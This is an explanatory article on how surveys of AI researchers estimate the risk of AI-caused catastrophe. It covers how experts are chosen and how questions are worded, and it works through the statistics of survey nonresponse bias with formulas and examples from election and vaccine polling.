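# Who speaks for experts on AI risk: the most-cited researchers, broader panels and the correction of survey nonresponse

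## Who counts as an expert on AI risk, and what are they asked?

For more than a decade, researchers have surveyed specialists in artificial intelligence about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A single expert is a poor guide to what the field thinks because experts disagree so widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A writer can support nearly any position by choosing which experts to cite. Surveys collect many experts' answers to the same question, but the results still depend on who is asked and how the question is worded.

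Two of the largest surveys asked AI researchers different questions and got answers that seem to conflict. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran a survey of AI researchers and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3% named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them. In the headline of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers "Our survey suggests not".

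Both results could be true of the same people. A homeowner may name a leaking roof as the main worry about the house and still think a fire likely enough to insure against. Working out how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the people surveyed requires a few terms from survey research.

### Populations, lists and missing answers

The target population is the group whose opinion a survey claims to describe, here AI researchers. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so survey teams work from a sampling frame, the list from which they choose whom to invite. Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The UCL team listed people with papers in four AI-related categories of arXiv, an online repository of research papers. The UCL list is broader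 and includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study the technology. The two surveys' results could therefore differ because they drew on different groups of people.

The response rate is the share of people invited who answered, but it depends on what counts as an answer. Grace and colleagues had 18,459 working email addresses and count anyone who answered at least one question, which gives 15%. The UCL team wrote to 99,516 authors and reports 7.6%, counting all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Katja Grace, who leads the 2023 survey and its predecessors for the research group AI Impacts, puts the UCL rate at 4% in the group's *FAQ*. Counting only the responses that entered the analysis gives that figure.

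People can be missing from the results in two ways. Unit nonresponse means that an invited person does not take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read through the questions after being invited in 2023 and declined because he thought many of them presupposed an existential threat. Item nonresponse means that a person takes the survey but leaves a question unanswered. This was rare in 2023: on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The organisers also assigned different versions of the extinction question at random to keep the survey short, so only 1,321 of the 2,778 participants answered the version quoted above. Readers sometimes mistake this for item nonresponse.

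Missing answers distort a survey's results when the people who don't respond hold different opinions from those who do. Survey researchers call this nonresponse bias. Refusals like Dietterich's could produce it, because his reason for declining was related to his view of the subject.

### Five ways of choosing experts

Some survey teams rank researchers by citations and invite those near the top. A common measure is the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. An h-index of 40, for example, means 40 papers cited at least 40 times each. This method finds the people whose work the field uses most, but it favours researchers with long careers or in crowded subfields. It misses young researchers who may know the newest systems best, and company researchers who publish little. Citations are also evidence of influence on AI research in general,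 and a highly cited researcher may not have studied how AI might go wrong.

Selecting experts by elected honours, such as fellowships of academies and learned societies, relies on the judgement of peers instead of citation counts. This avoids some distortions, such as a researcher ranking highly because of one very popular dataset. But societies usually elect people for work sustained over many years, from communities the existing fellows already know, and the groups are small enough that a few refusals to participate can change a survey's result.

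Defining experts as people who have published at named venues includes far more people. Anyone with a paper accepted in the chosen period qualifies, even a doctoral student listed as third author. Respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years. The method's great strength is that outsiders can check the list and the organisers cannot choose people for their opinions. Its largest gap is in its coverage of industry researchers. The UCL team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies use it, but 77% of its respondents still worked in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' views may become harder to hear as the work moves into companies with an interest in secrecy.

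Company staff's views do reach the public in ways other than surveys. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave one employee's estimate. Neither is a substitute for a survey. A list of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues saw the statement and declined to sign.

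A fourth way to choose experts is by membership of a professional body. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a poll of 475 AAAI members. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Membership rolls can include teachers, practitioners and researchers from older branches of AI who seldom appear at machine-learning conferences, but they leave out anyone who saw no reason to join.

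Finally, organisers can recruit a panel, either by approaching people they judge knowledgeable or by asking experts to nominate others. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. A panel can include people whom author lists miss, such as economists, policy researchers and, above all, risk specialists who do not build models. However, the result depends on whom the recruiters consider an expert. AI Impacts counts it as a strength of its own survey that it wrote to every author it could reach and did not rely on "less transparent judgments of expertise".

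A panel's average estimate of AI risk depends a good deal on its mix of specialisms. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012–2014. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. If those figures are group averages, a panel split evenly between the two groups would average 13.5%, and a panel with one member in ten from the speculative fields would average 8.3%.

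Self-selection can move the figure much further. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same extinction question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median in the 40–60% band before the event. Some of the gap from 5% may be because the wording differed slightly, the audience chose from bands while the researchers typed in a number, and the audience was asked more than two years later. But people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are clearly not representative of any wider group.

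### Types of question

Surveys of AI risk mostly use four kinds of question.

| Type | Wording | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five outcomes that share 100% | median 5%, mean 9% | Grace and colleagues |
| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | median 5%, mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
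| Ranking of worries | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | existential risk 3.4% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Agreement with a statement | "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 78% agree | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |

The two probability questions look alike but differ in their assumptions and answer format. For the first, respondents assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist, then divide 100% among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". For the second, they give a single number without being told to assume this. The first question has a much lower mean, even though it takes very advanced AI for granted and covers more kinds of disaster, both of which would be expected to raise the figure. Perhaps respondents give bad outcomes less probability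 when they also have to assign some to good ones.

The extinction question produced a similar inconsistency. A version that mentioned only human inability to control AI had a median of 10%, twice that of the version covering AI advances in general, although the narrower event cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the figures are evidently rough. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of rare events. Grace doubts that the AI researchers who answered 5% really had such tiny probabilities in mind. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt they had to enter a whole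 number, would more naturally enter 0 or 1.

O'Donovan and colleagues object, more basically, that asking for probabilities treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and conceals how varied and uncertain their views are. Their open question avoids that, but a ranking of concerns doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks each one is. To be counted among the 3.4%, a respondent generally had to put existential risk ahead of misinformation, job losses, malicious use and everything else, and someone who thought extinction 10% likely might well not have done so. Grace also remarks that AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues than about human extinction. The two teams agree on that point, but Karanam's "suggests not" goes further than the question allows.

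Agree-or-disagree statements have the opposite weakness, because they are very easy to agree with. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), an early example, asked AI researchers whether "the potential for an existential threat to humanity is a relevant issue" for AI research and development. A researcher could agree whether they put the danger at one in a thousand or one in two.

Surveys also ask experts about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may hold that view because they fear extinction or because they worry about jobs, so the figure cannot be converted into an estimate of risk.

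### Why the median and the mean differ

The same 1,321 answers from 2023 have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and writers quote one or the other, sometimes without saying which. Suppose five researchers give these probabilities:

1%, 2%, 5%, 12%, 60%

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 80 / 5 = 16%. One person's answer of 60% makes up three quarters of that sum. If it fell to 20%, the mean would halve to 8% and the median would stay at 5%. If instead the middle researcher's answer fell from 5% to 2%, the median would drop to 2% and the mean would fall only to 15.4%.

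Answers about extinction tend to have this lopsided shape because many are close to zero and none can go below it, while there is plenty of room above. The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean also reflects how worried the worried minority is, which a reader may want to know, but it is sensitive to a few very high answers and to whether the people who give them are more inclined to take part. The share of respondents above some threshold is less sensitive to a few very high answers, though it still depends on who takes part. Between 41% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the extinction question.

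The choice between the median and the mean can change what a comparison appears to show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models with those of the same 1,321 researchers. The 10% in its title is above the researchers' median but below their mean, so the models' estimate can look either higher or lower than the researchers'.

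### What the field believes, and who is right

People who cite these surveys often confuse two questions: what AI researchers believe, and whose beliefs are the better guide to the risk. A survey can answer the first more accurately with a better sampling frame, more replies and careful correction for nonresponse. Even if every AI researcher replied, the survey would not settle the second, because the whole field could be mistaken.

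Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are experts in AI but have, as far as the organisers know, no unusual skill at forecasting. The case for listening to them is that they know the technology and have watched it develop. People who forecast nearer events can build up a track record, but nobody can do so for extinction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's judgement against. They also observe that colleagues who share a background, an employer and the same evidence still disagree widely about how soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it is.

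Specialists in AI safety show why the two questions need separate answers. If they reply to a survey more readily than their colleagues, they will be overrepresented, and an analyst estimating what the field believes should give each of their responses less weight. Response rates don't help decide whether the specialists are right about the risk. One might trust them more than other researchers because they have studied the danger longest, or less because people who already feared it were the most likely to choose that work.

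## When does a low response rate distort the result?

Suppose a survey team writes to 1,000 AI researchers, 250 of whom think a catastrophe from AI is likely enough to worry about. Replies come from 75 of those 250 and from 75 of the other 750. Half of the 150 answers are from worried researchers, so the team reports that 50% are worried when the true share is 25%.

The error arose because 30% of the worried researchers replied but only 10% of the others did. Had 15% of each group replied, the overall response rate would still have been 15%, but the team's estimate would have been close to 25%.

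### Two formulas for the bias

Survey statisticians write this error in two standard forms. The simpler one compares the people who answered with the people who did not. Let f be the share of invited people who answer. The mean for everyone invited is then a mixture:

mean of everyone = f × (mean of respondents) + (1 − f) × (mean of non-respondents)

For a yes-or-no question, the mean is just the share who say yes. Subtracting the mean of everyone from the mean of respondents leaves the nonresponse bias:

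bias = (1 − f) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

In the example, 175 of the 850 researchers who didn't respond are worried, or 20.6%. That is 29.4 points lower than the share among respondents. Multiplying this gap by the nonresponse rate, 0.85, gives the 25-point error.

Nonresponse bias is the share of people who don't answer multiplied by the gap between those who answer and those who don't, so neither factor alone shows how large the bias is. A survey with a 15% response rate and a 2-point gap is off by 1.7 points, while one with a 60% response rate and a 10-point gap is off by 4. According to the US National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), falling response rates increase the potential for bias, but not necessarily the bias itself. A high response rate still gives some protection. If 90% of people answer, even a 29-point gap moves the result by only 3 points,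 whereas at 15% most of the gap ends up in the estimate. Under the federal rules that the Council describes, US agencies must analyse nonresponse bias whenever they expect a response rate below 80%.

The gap formula treats everyone as either a respondent or a non-respondent. In practice, a researcher might reply in a quiet week and ignore the same email before a conference deadline. The other standard form therefore starts from response propensity, the probability that a given person answers. Call it p, and let y be the person's opinion, 1 for worried and 0 for not. Each person counts towards the expected result in proportion to p, so the respondents' mean is roughly the average of p × y divided by the average of p. Subtracting the average of y gives:

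bias ≈ (covariance of p and y) / (average p)

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, and it is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. In the example, the average of p × y is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and the average propensity times the average opinion is 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375. The covariance is therefore 0.075 − 0.0375 = 0.0375. Dividing it by the average propensity, 0.15, gives 0.25, the same 25 points.

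Written this way, the formula distinguishes nonresponse that causes bias from nonresponse that doesn't. A spam filter that blocks invitations regardless of the recipients' opinions lowers the average propensity to respond but creates no bias. The formula also shows why reminders may not reduce bias. If the team sends enough of them to make everyone twice as likely to answer, 60% of the worried and 20% of the rest respond. The response rate rises to 30%, but the team still reports that 50% are worried.

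### How well response rates predict bias

To measure nonresponse bias directly, researchers need to know something about the people who did not answer, for example from official records. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) compiles 959 estimates of this bias from 59 methodological studies designed to measure it. The response rate had very little correlation with the size of the bias. The National Research Council, citing a 2006 article by Robert Groves on household surveys among other work, also notes that nobody has shown that raising a survey's response rate automatically reduces its bias.

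Some of that weakness comes from the comparison itself. All the estimates from one survey share a single response rate, so the rate cannot explain why bias varies from one question to the next, and it can vary a great deal. In *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* (2017), Brick and Tourangeau reanalyzed the same data, treating the 959 estimates as 59 clusters and giving each survey one composite score for bias. The survey methodologist James Wagner points out in *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017) that their results depended somewhat on how they built the score. The response rate is therefore still a poor guide to the bias in any single estimate, but surveys with low response rates could be more biased on average.

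How much a low response rate distorts the result depends on the survey's topic. The National Research Council describes a five-day survey with a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one with a 50% rate. Their results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points in the other seven. But even a fairly high response rate doesn't guarantee an accurate result. The Belgian health survey had a response rate of 61.4%, and its estimate of how many people were in poor health was 19% lower than that of the census, which 96.5% of people answered.

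The best-known example of this distortion is in estimates of volunteering. People who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates tend to overstate how many Americans volunteer. The bias persists within demographic groups, so weighting by those groups cannot remove it. Pew Research Center found that phone polls also overstate the share of adults who took part in a sports or recreation group during the previous year, by about 16 percentage points. It did not find substantial bias in estimates of partisanship or religious affiliation.

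The same could happen within a survey of AI researchers. Worry about AI might make someone more willing to answer a questionnaire about its future, and so might enthusiasm. Nonresponse could then badly distort the results for a question about extinction without distorting those for a question about the respondent's favourite programming language.

### Why a large sample does not remove the bias

Collecting more answers does not reduce nonresponse bias, because neither bias formula contains the number of answers. If a survey team invites ten times as many people with the same habits of answering, it gets ten times as many answers and the same bias. The usual margin of error falls to about a third of its former size because sampling error shrinks, which encourages people to trust the larger survey even though its estimate is no closer to the truth.

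The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave this problem an exact form. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaced each person's propensity with a record of what the person did, 1 for answering and 0 for not answering. The covariance formula then holds exactly for the survey in hand. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the answering record is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f, the average of that record, gives:

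error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and opinion across the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

Suppose f is 0.15 and the correlation is 0.05, which most researchers would call small. The middle factor is √(0.85/0.15), or 2.38, so the error is 0.05 × 2.38, or about 0.12 standard deviations. On a question that divides the population evenly, σ is 0.5 and the error is about 6 percentage points. A gap of 3.6 percentage points in response rates is enough to produce that correlation, with 16.8% of the people who hold the view answering and 13.2% of those who do not.

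A simple random sample of m people, all of whom answer, has a typical error of σ/√m. This matches the error of 0.119σ when m = 1/0.119², or about 70. If the survey has 2,800 answers, roughly as many as Grace and colleagues collected in 2023, they are as informative about the population's mean as a random sample of about 70. An analyst who ignored nonresponse would report a margin of error of just under 2 points, less than a third of the actual error.

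Researchers can't calculate the correlation from the answers alone, because everyone in the data answered. They need an outside source for the true result, such as an election. Meng used a large 2016 survey of American voters to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeats the estimate for 2024 and finds a correlation of about −0.003 for Trump among actual voters, and a slight overstatement of support for Kamala Harris.

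The correlation's possible range depends on the share of people who answer, so these values are not necessarily reassuring even though they are far below 0.05. When 1% of an evenly divided population answers, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.1, even if every respondent is on the same side. When 15% answers, the limit is 0.42. A correlation measured in a national poll therefore cannot simply be applied to a survey of researchers.

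### The vaccine surveys of 2021

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checked three online surveys against official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Invited people who took part | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points |
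| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021, the Facebook survey collected a quarter of a million answers a week, but its estimate was only as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. A random sample of 10 people from an evenly split population is typically off by about 16 points, and the Facebook survey's error was similar.

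In this case, the survey with the highest participation rate was the most accurate, but the three surveys also differed in how they recruited participants. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and lent tablets to people without internet access, while the Facebook survey could reach only Facebook users. Statistical adjustment explained little of the difference. The Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, its error grew by only one point. Small surveys are not always accurate either. Of three other small or medium-sized online polls that Bradley and colleagues examined, two missed the official figure.

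Later work found errors of this kind elsewhere. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checks 34 German surveys against vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59. The errors range from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high, with a median size of 9.8. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India, a Facebook-based one with a median of 25,000 answers and another with 2,700. The larger survey overstated vaccine uptake by 37 points on average and the smaller one by 14.

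*Big data, big problems* (2021), a published reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that Meng's framework does not account for errors other than sampling bias and does not help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first objection is partly right. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" among the options, while the other two surveys asked respondents directly whether they had received it. The calculated correlation includes any effect of this difference in wording. Bradley and colleagues accept that a correlation calculated from total error is a general index of data quality and no longer strictly a correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated.

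Their evidence on trends is stronger, because the two big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. This can happen even if nobody's willingness to answer changes. Early in 2021, vaccination depended largely on eligibility. Later it depended more on personal choice, and so perhaps on the same traits that make people answer surveys. Comparing successive surveys of AI researchers carries a similar risk, because the bias can grow even if the organiser uses the same invitation each time.

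Applying Meng's identity to researchers also requires choosing f. The Household Pulse's 75,000 respondents were about 7% of the million adults the Census Bureau contacted but only 0.03% of all American adults. The response rate is the right f only if the people invited are themselves representative. For a survey of conference authors, f = 0.15 therefore suits a claim about the invited authors. A claim about everyone working on AI, including company researchers who never publish, requires a smaller f, whose exact value is unknown.

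### What the missing answers could hide

Without a vaccination register or an election result, an analyst can still work out the range of possible truths. Worst-case bounds do this with no assumptions about the people who did not answer. Let s be the share of respondents who hold a view. They make up f × s of the population. If no non-respondent holds the view, that is the whole total, and if every non-respondent holds it, the total is higher by 1 − f. The true share t therefore lies between:

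f × s and f × s + (1 − f)

If 15% of a population responds and half of those respondents hold a view, the share of the whole population that holds it is at least 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%, if no nonrespondents hold it, and at most 7.5% + 85% = 92.5%, if they all do. The width of this range is always 1 − f, where f is the response rate, so extra answers narrow it only if they raise the response rate. The median is even less constrained, because once more than half the population is missing, it could be any value on the scale.

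Survey researchers have long found such bounds frustrating. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, considers a survey that 75% of people answer, where half the respondents are women. The true share of women could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%, a range it dismisses as "so large as to be meaningless". The 2023 survey of AI authors had one-fifth of that response rate, so its bounds are wider still. But their width shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

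Analysts can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how far non-respondents differ from respondents. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) illustrates this with six people whose values lie between 0 and 1. The analyst sees only three of the values, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1. The overall mean could be anywhere from 0.05, if the missing values are all 0, to 0.55, if they are all 1. If the analyst assumes that the average of the missing values is within 0.1 of the observed average, the range narrows to between 0.05 and 0.15. But the true mean in the example is 0.417, so the assumption would have led to a range that excludes it.

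For the AI researchers, assuming that respondents and non-respondents differ by at most 10 points in either direction would narrow the range from 7.5–92.5% to 41.5–58.5%. The midpoint is the 50% that the survey would have reported anyway. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), a paper on election polls, points out that a conventional estimate is at the middle of such a range whenever the allowed gaps are symmetric. It calls weighting and imputation (filling in missing answers with predicted ones) "useless" when the pollster knows nothing about non-respondents' opinions. Both methods assume something about those opinions, usually that respondents and non-respondents with the same background think alike.

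It is often easier to reason about who answers than about a gap in opinions. Suppose people who hold a view are k times as likely to answer as people who do not. If the others answer at rate r, then holders answer at rate kr. Respondents who hold the view make up ktr of the population, and respondents who do not make up (1 − t)r. The observed share is the first of these divided by their sum, and r cancels:

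s = kt / (kt + 1 − t)

With t = 0.25 and k = 3, the observed share is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5, as in the opening example. Solving for the true share gives t = s / (s + k(1 − s)). If half of respondents are worried, the true share is a quarter only if worried researchers are three times as likely to answer as the rest (k = 3). An even smaller true share would need a larger k. If worried researchers are instead a third as likely to answer, the true share is 75%.

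The table gives the true share for several observed shares and values of k.

| Observed share | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 5.3% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 33.3% | 25% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 72.7% | 66.7% | 57.1% | 44.4% |

If 80% of respondents hold a view, it is still the majority view among everyone invited unless people who hold it were at least four times as likely to respond as people who don't. A bare majority would disappear if its members were even slightly more likely to respond.

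The response rate drops out of the formula, but it limits how large k can be. If 80% of people answer and half of the respondents hold the view, k cannot exceed 1.5, the value it reaches when everyone who holds the view answers. At a 15% response rate with the same split among respondents, k could be as high as 12. That maximum corresponds to the lower worst-case bound, where 7.5% of the population hold the view and all of them answer, along with about 8% of everyone else.

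Statisticians have developed the same idea for answers that are numbers, such as a probability of extinction. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee in which each person's unknown chance of entering the sample may lie anywhere between two fixed limits. For a yes-or-no view, the formula above gives the extreme cases when k equals the ratio of those limits or its inverse. Miratrix and colleagues narrow the range of possible averages by also assuming something about the shape of the answers in the population, for instance that they are symmetric. Symmetry would be a poor assumption for estimates of extinction risk, which are lopsided.

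The election and vaccine figures give a rough idea of how large k is in practice. In an evenly divided electorate with 1% answering, Meng's correlation of −0.005 means that other voters were about 1.1 times as likely to answer as Trump's supporters. In March 2021, the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 46% when the official figure was 35.2%, which implies a k of about 1.6. A given k can produce an error of at most (√k − 1)/(√k + 1), so the survey's later error of 17 points required a k of at least 2, and the 37-point error in India at least 4.7. Those values also reflect differences between Facebook users and everyone else, which don't arise when a survey team emails every author on a list and makes claims only about those authors.

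A k of 3 among AI researchers would therefore be large but not unheard of. Some invited researchers do decide whether to answer based on their views on the subject, as Thomas Dietterich did in 2023. No register records what AI researchers believe, so evidence about k has to come from the people who did not reply.

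## How is nonresponse bias tested and corrected?

The most direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to persuade some of them to answer. When a survey team can't do that, it can compare respondents with non-respondents using facts recorded about everyone it invited, or guess non-respondents' opinions from those of people who replied late. Each method relies on an assumption about why people don't respond, and some need preparation before the first invitations go out.

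### Preventing the bias

Raising the response rate does little to reduce bias if the same kinds of people still stay away, so prevention works best when it weakens the link between people's opinions and their decision to answer. Armstrong and Overton (1977), in *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys*, describe the "interest hypothesis" that people who are more interested in a questionnaire's subject answer more readily. This distorts the results on any question where opinion is correlated with interest. An invitation to a survey on "catastrophic risk from AI" would probably attract people who already think about that risk often. For this reason, Grace and colleagues described their 2023 survey only vaguely in their emails. But a vague invitation can't stop people from declining after they read the questions, as Thomas Dietterich did.

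Payment gives people with little interest in the subject another reason to answer. Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a pilot group of 5% of their addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered the money to everyone. But payment may lower the quality of the answers. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death*, a 2015 statistics paper that analyses survey incentives, notes that people persuaded by payment may be less motivated to fill in the questionnaire thoroughly.

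Reminders are cheaper than payment and can raise response rates more. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, analyse a survey emailed to 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities. The organisers randomly assigned incentives and up to two reminders. Some professors could win a gift card, vote on which charities would get a donation, or both. About 1.9% of those offered no incentive and sent no reminder completed the survey, compared with 4.5% of those given both incentives and two reminders. Most of the increase came from the reminders. Overall nonresponse was almost 97%, whereas Armstrong and Overton wrote in 1977 that mail surveys could usually keep it under 30%.

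Fewer people give up partway if the questionnaire is short, which is one reason to give each participant only some of the questions.

### Comparing people who answered with people who did not

Suppose a survey team invites 1,000 AI researchers, 100 of whom are highly cited (here, in the top tenth by citations). Sixty of the highly cited researchers and 180 of the other 900 are worried about a catastrophe, so the true share is 240 in 1,000, or 24%. The team gets answers from 40 of the highly cited researchers (40%) and 135 of the others (15%). Suppose for now that, within each group, worry doesn't affect who answers. Then 24 of the 40 highly cited respondents and 27 of the other 135 are worried, so the raw result is 51 out of 175, or 29.1%.

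The team doesn't know that the true share is 24%, but it can look up everyone's citations. A non-respondent comparison of this kind needs only traits that are on record for the whole list. Here it shows that highly cited researchers are 23% of the respondents and 10% of the people invited. How much this matters depends on how different their opinions are. When opinion doesn't affect response within the groups, the error is:

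error = (group's share of respondents − group's share of the list) × (group's opinion − everyone else's opinion)

In the example this is (0.229 − 0.10) × (60 − 20), or 5.1 percentage points. If none of the highly cited researchers had answered, the raw result would have been 20%, which is only 4 points too low. So a tenth of a field can't distort the average very much by not answering, even if its opinions are very different from everyone else's.

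Respondents to the professors' survey were similar to non-respondents on such comparisons. Myers and Tham report that the two groups' universities generally differed by 4–6% in research funding, and that the professors' own grants and publications did not differ significantly. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), which uses the same survey, adds that respondents were slightly more likely to be full professors.

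These results are reassuring about funding and seniority, but Armstrong and Overton warn that even if some items are free from bias, it is often hard to conclude that the others are too. Comparing a sample with known facts about the population can still reveal that it is badly skewed. Armstrong and Overton say this check could have averted the failure of the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt.

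### Early and late answers

People who answer a survey only after a reminder came close to not answering at all. If reluctance is a matter of degree, their opinions should be closer than those of early respondents to the opinions of people who never answered. Researchers need only the date of each answer to compare early and late respondents.

Armstrong and Overton used published mail surveys to test whether the trend in answers between the first two mailings predicts which way the answers to a third will go. On 63 questions where later answers had differed significantly from earlier ones, the predictions were right 89% of the time. They also asked three business-school professors to guess the direction of any bias from descriptions of the surveys. On questions that were biased, the average professor was right 66% of the time, wrong 9% of the time, and otherwise missed the bias. Three untrained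 judges, a housewife and two high-school students, did about as well once they knew the interest hypothesis. When Armstrong and Overton made predictions only where the professors' consensus agreed with the trend, they were wrong on one of 39 questions and had no prediction for the other 24.

Estimating the size of the bias is harder. Say that in the example 100 researchers answer the first email, 30 of them worried, and 75 more answer a reminder, 21 of them worried. The share falls from 30% to 28%. Armstrong and Overton describe three ways to use such a trend:

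| Assumption about the 825 non-respondents | Worried among them | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They resemble the people who answered the reminder | 28% | 28.2% |
| They resemble the last person to answer, with the trend extended to that point | 28 − 2 × (17.5 − 10)/17.5 = 27.1% | 27.5% |
| The trend continues to the middle of the non-respondents | 28 − 2 × (100 − 10)/17.5 = 17.7% | 19.7% |

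The true figure, 24%, lies between the last two estimates, and the dates don't show which is better. The trend is also very weak evidence, because a two-point difference between samples of 100 and 75 answers could easily be chance.

In the old mail surveys, the choice of method made little difference. On questions where Armstrong and Overton expected bias, the average error was 4.8% of the correct figure without extrapolation and between 2.5% and 3.3% with it. But even the five surveys with the lowest response rates had reached 60% on average by the third mailing. Extrapolating from a survey with a 15% response rate means extending the trend much further. Most of these tests also compared the predictions with the answers of people who responded to a later mailing, and people who never respond could differ from them.

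A more basic objection is that reluctance to respond may not be a single scale. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues linked a labour market survey to administrative records for the full population, so they could also see outcomes for people who had not taken part. Payment and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Someone who answers a third email may therefore be very different from someone who would answer only for money.

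*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) develops a modern version of the early-and-late method that treats reluctance to respond as a single scale. It concludes that methods using random payments as well as repeated requests may do better in some cases, but that its own method is probably better than no correction when a survey has not varied payments.

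### Following up a random subsample

A survey team can also choose some non-respondents at random and try much harder to get answers from them, for example by telephoning, paying more or cutting the questionnaire to one question. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this in 1946, in an article excerpted in 2004 as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. The team then uses the follow-up answers to estimate how all the non-respondents would have answered.

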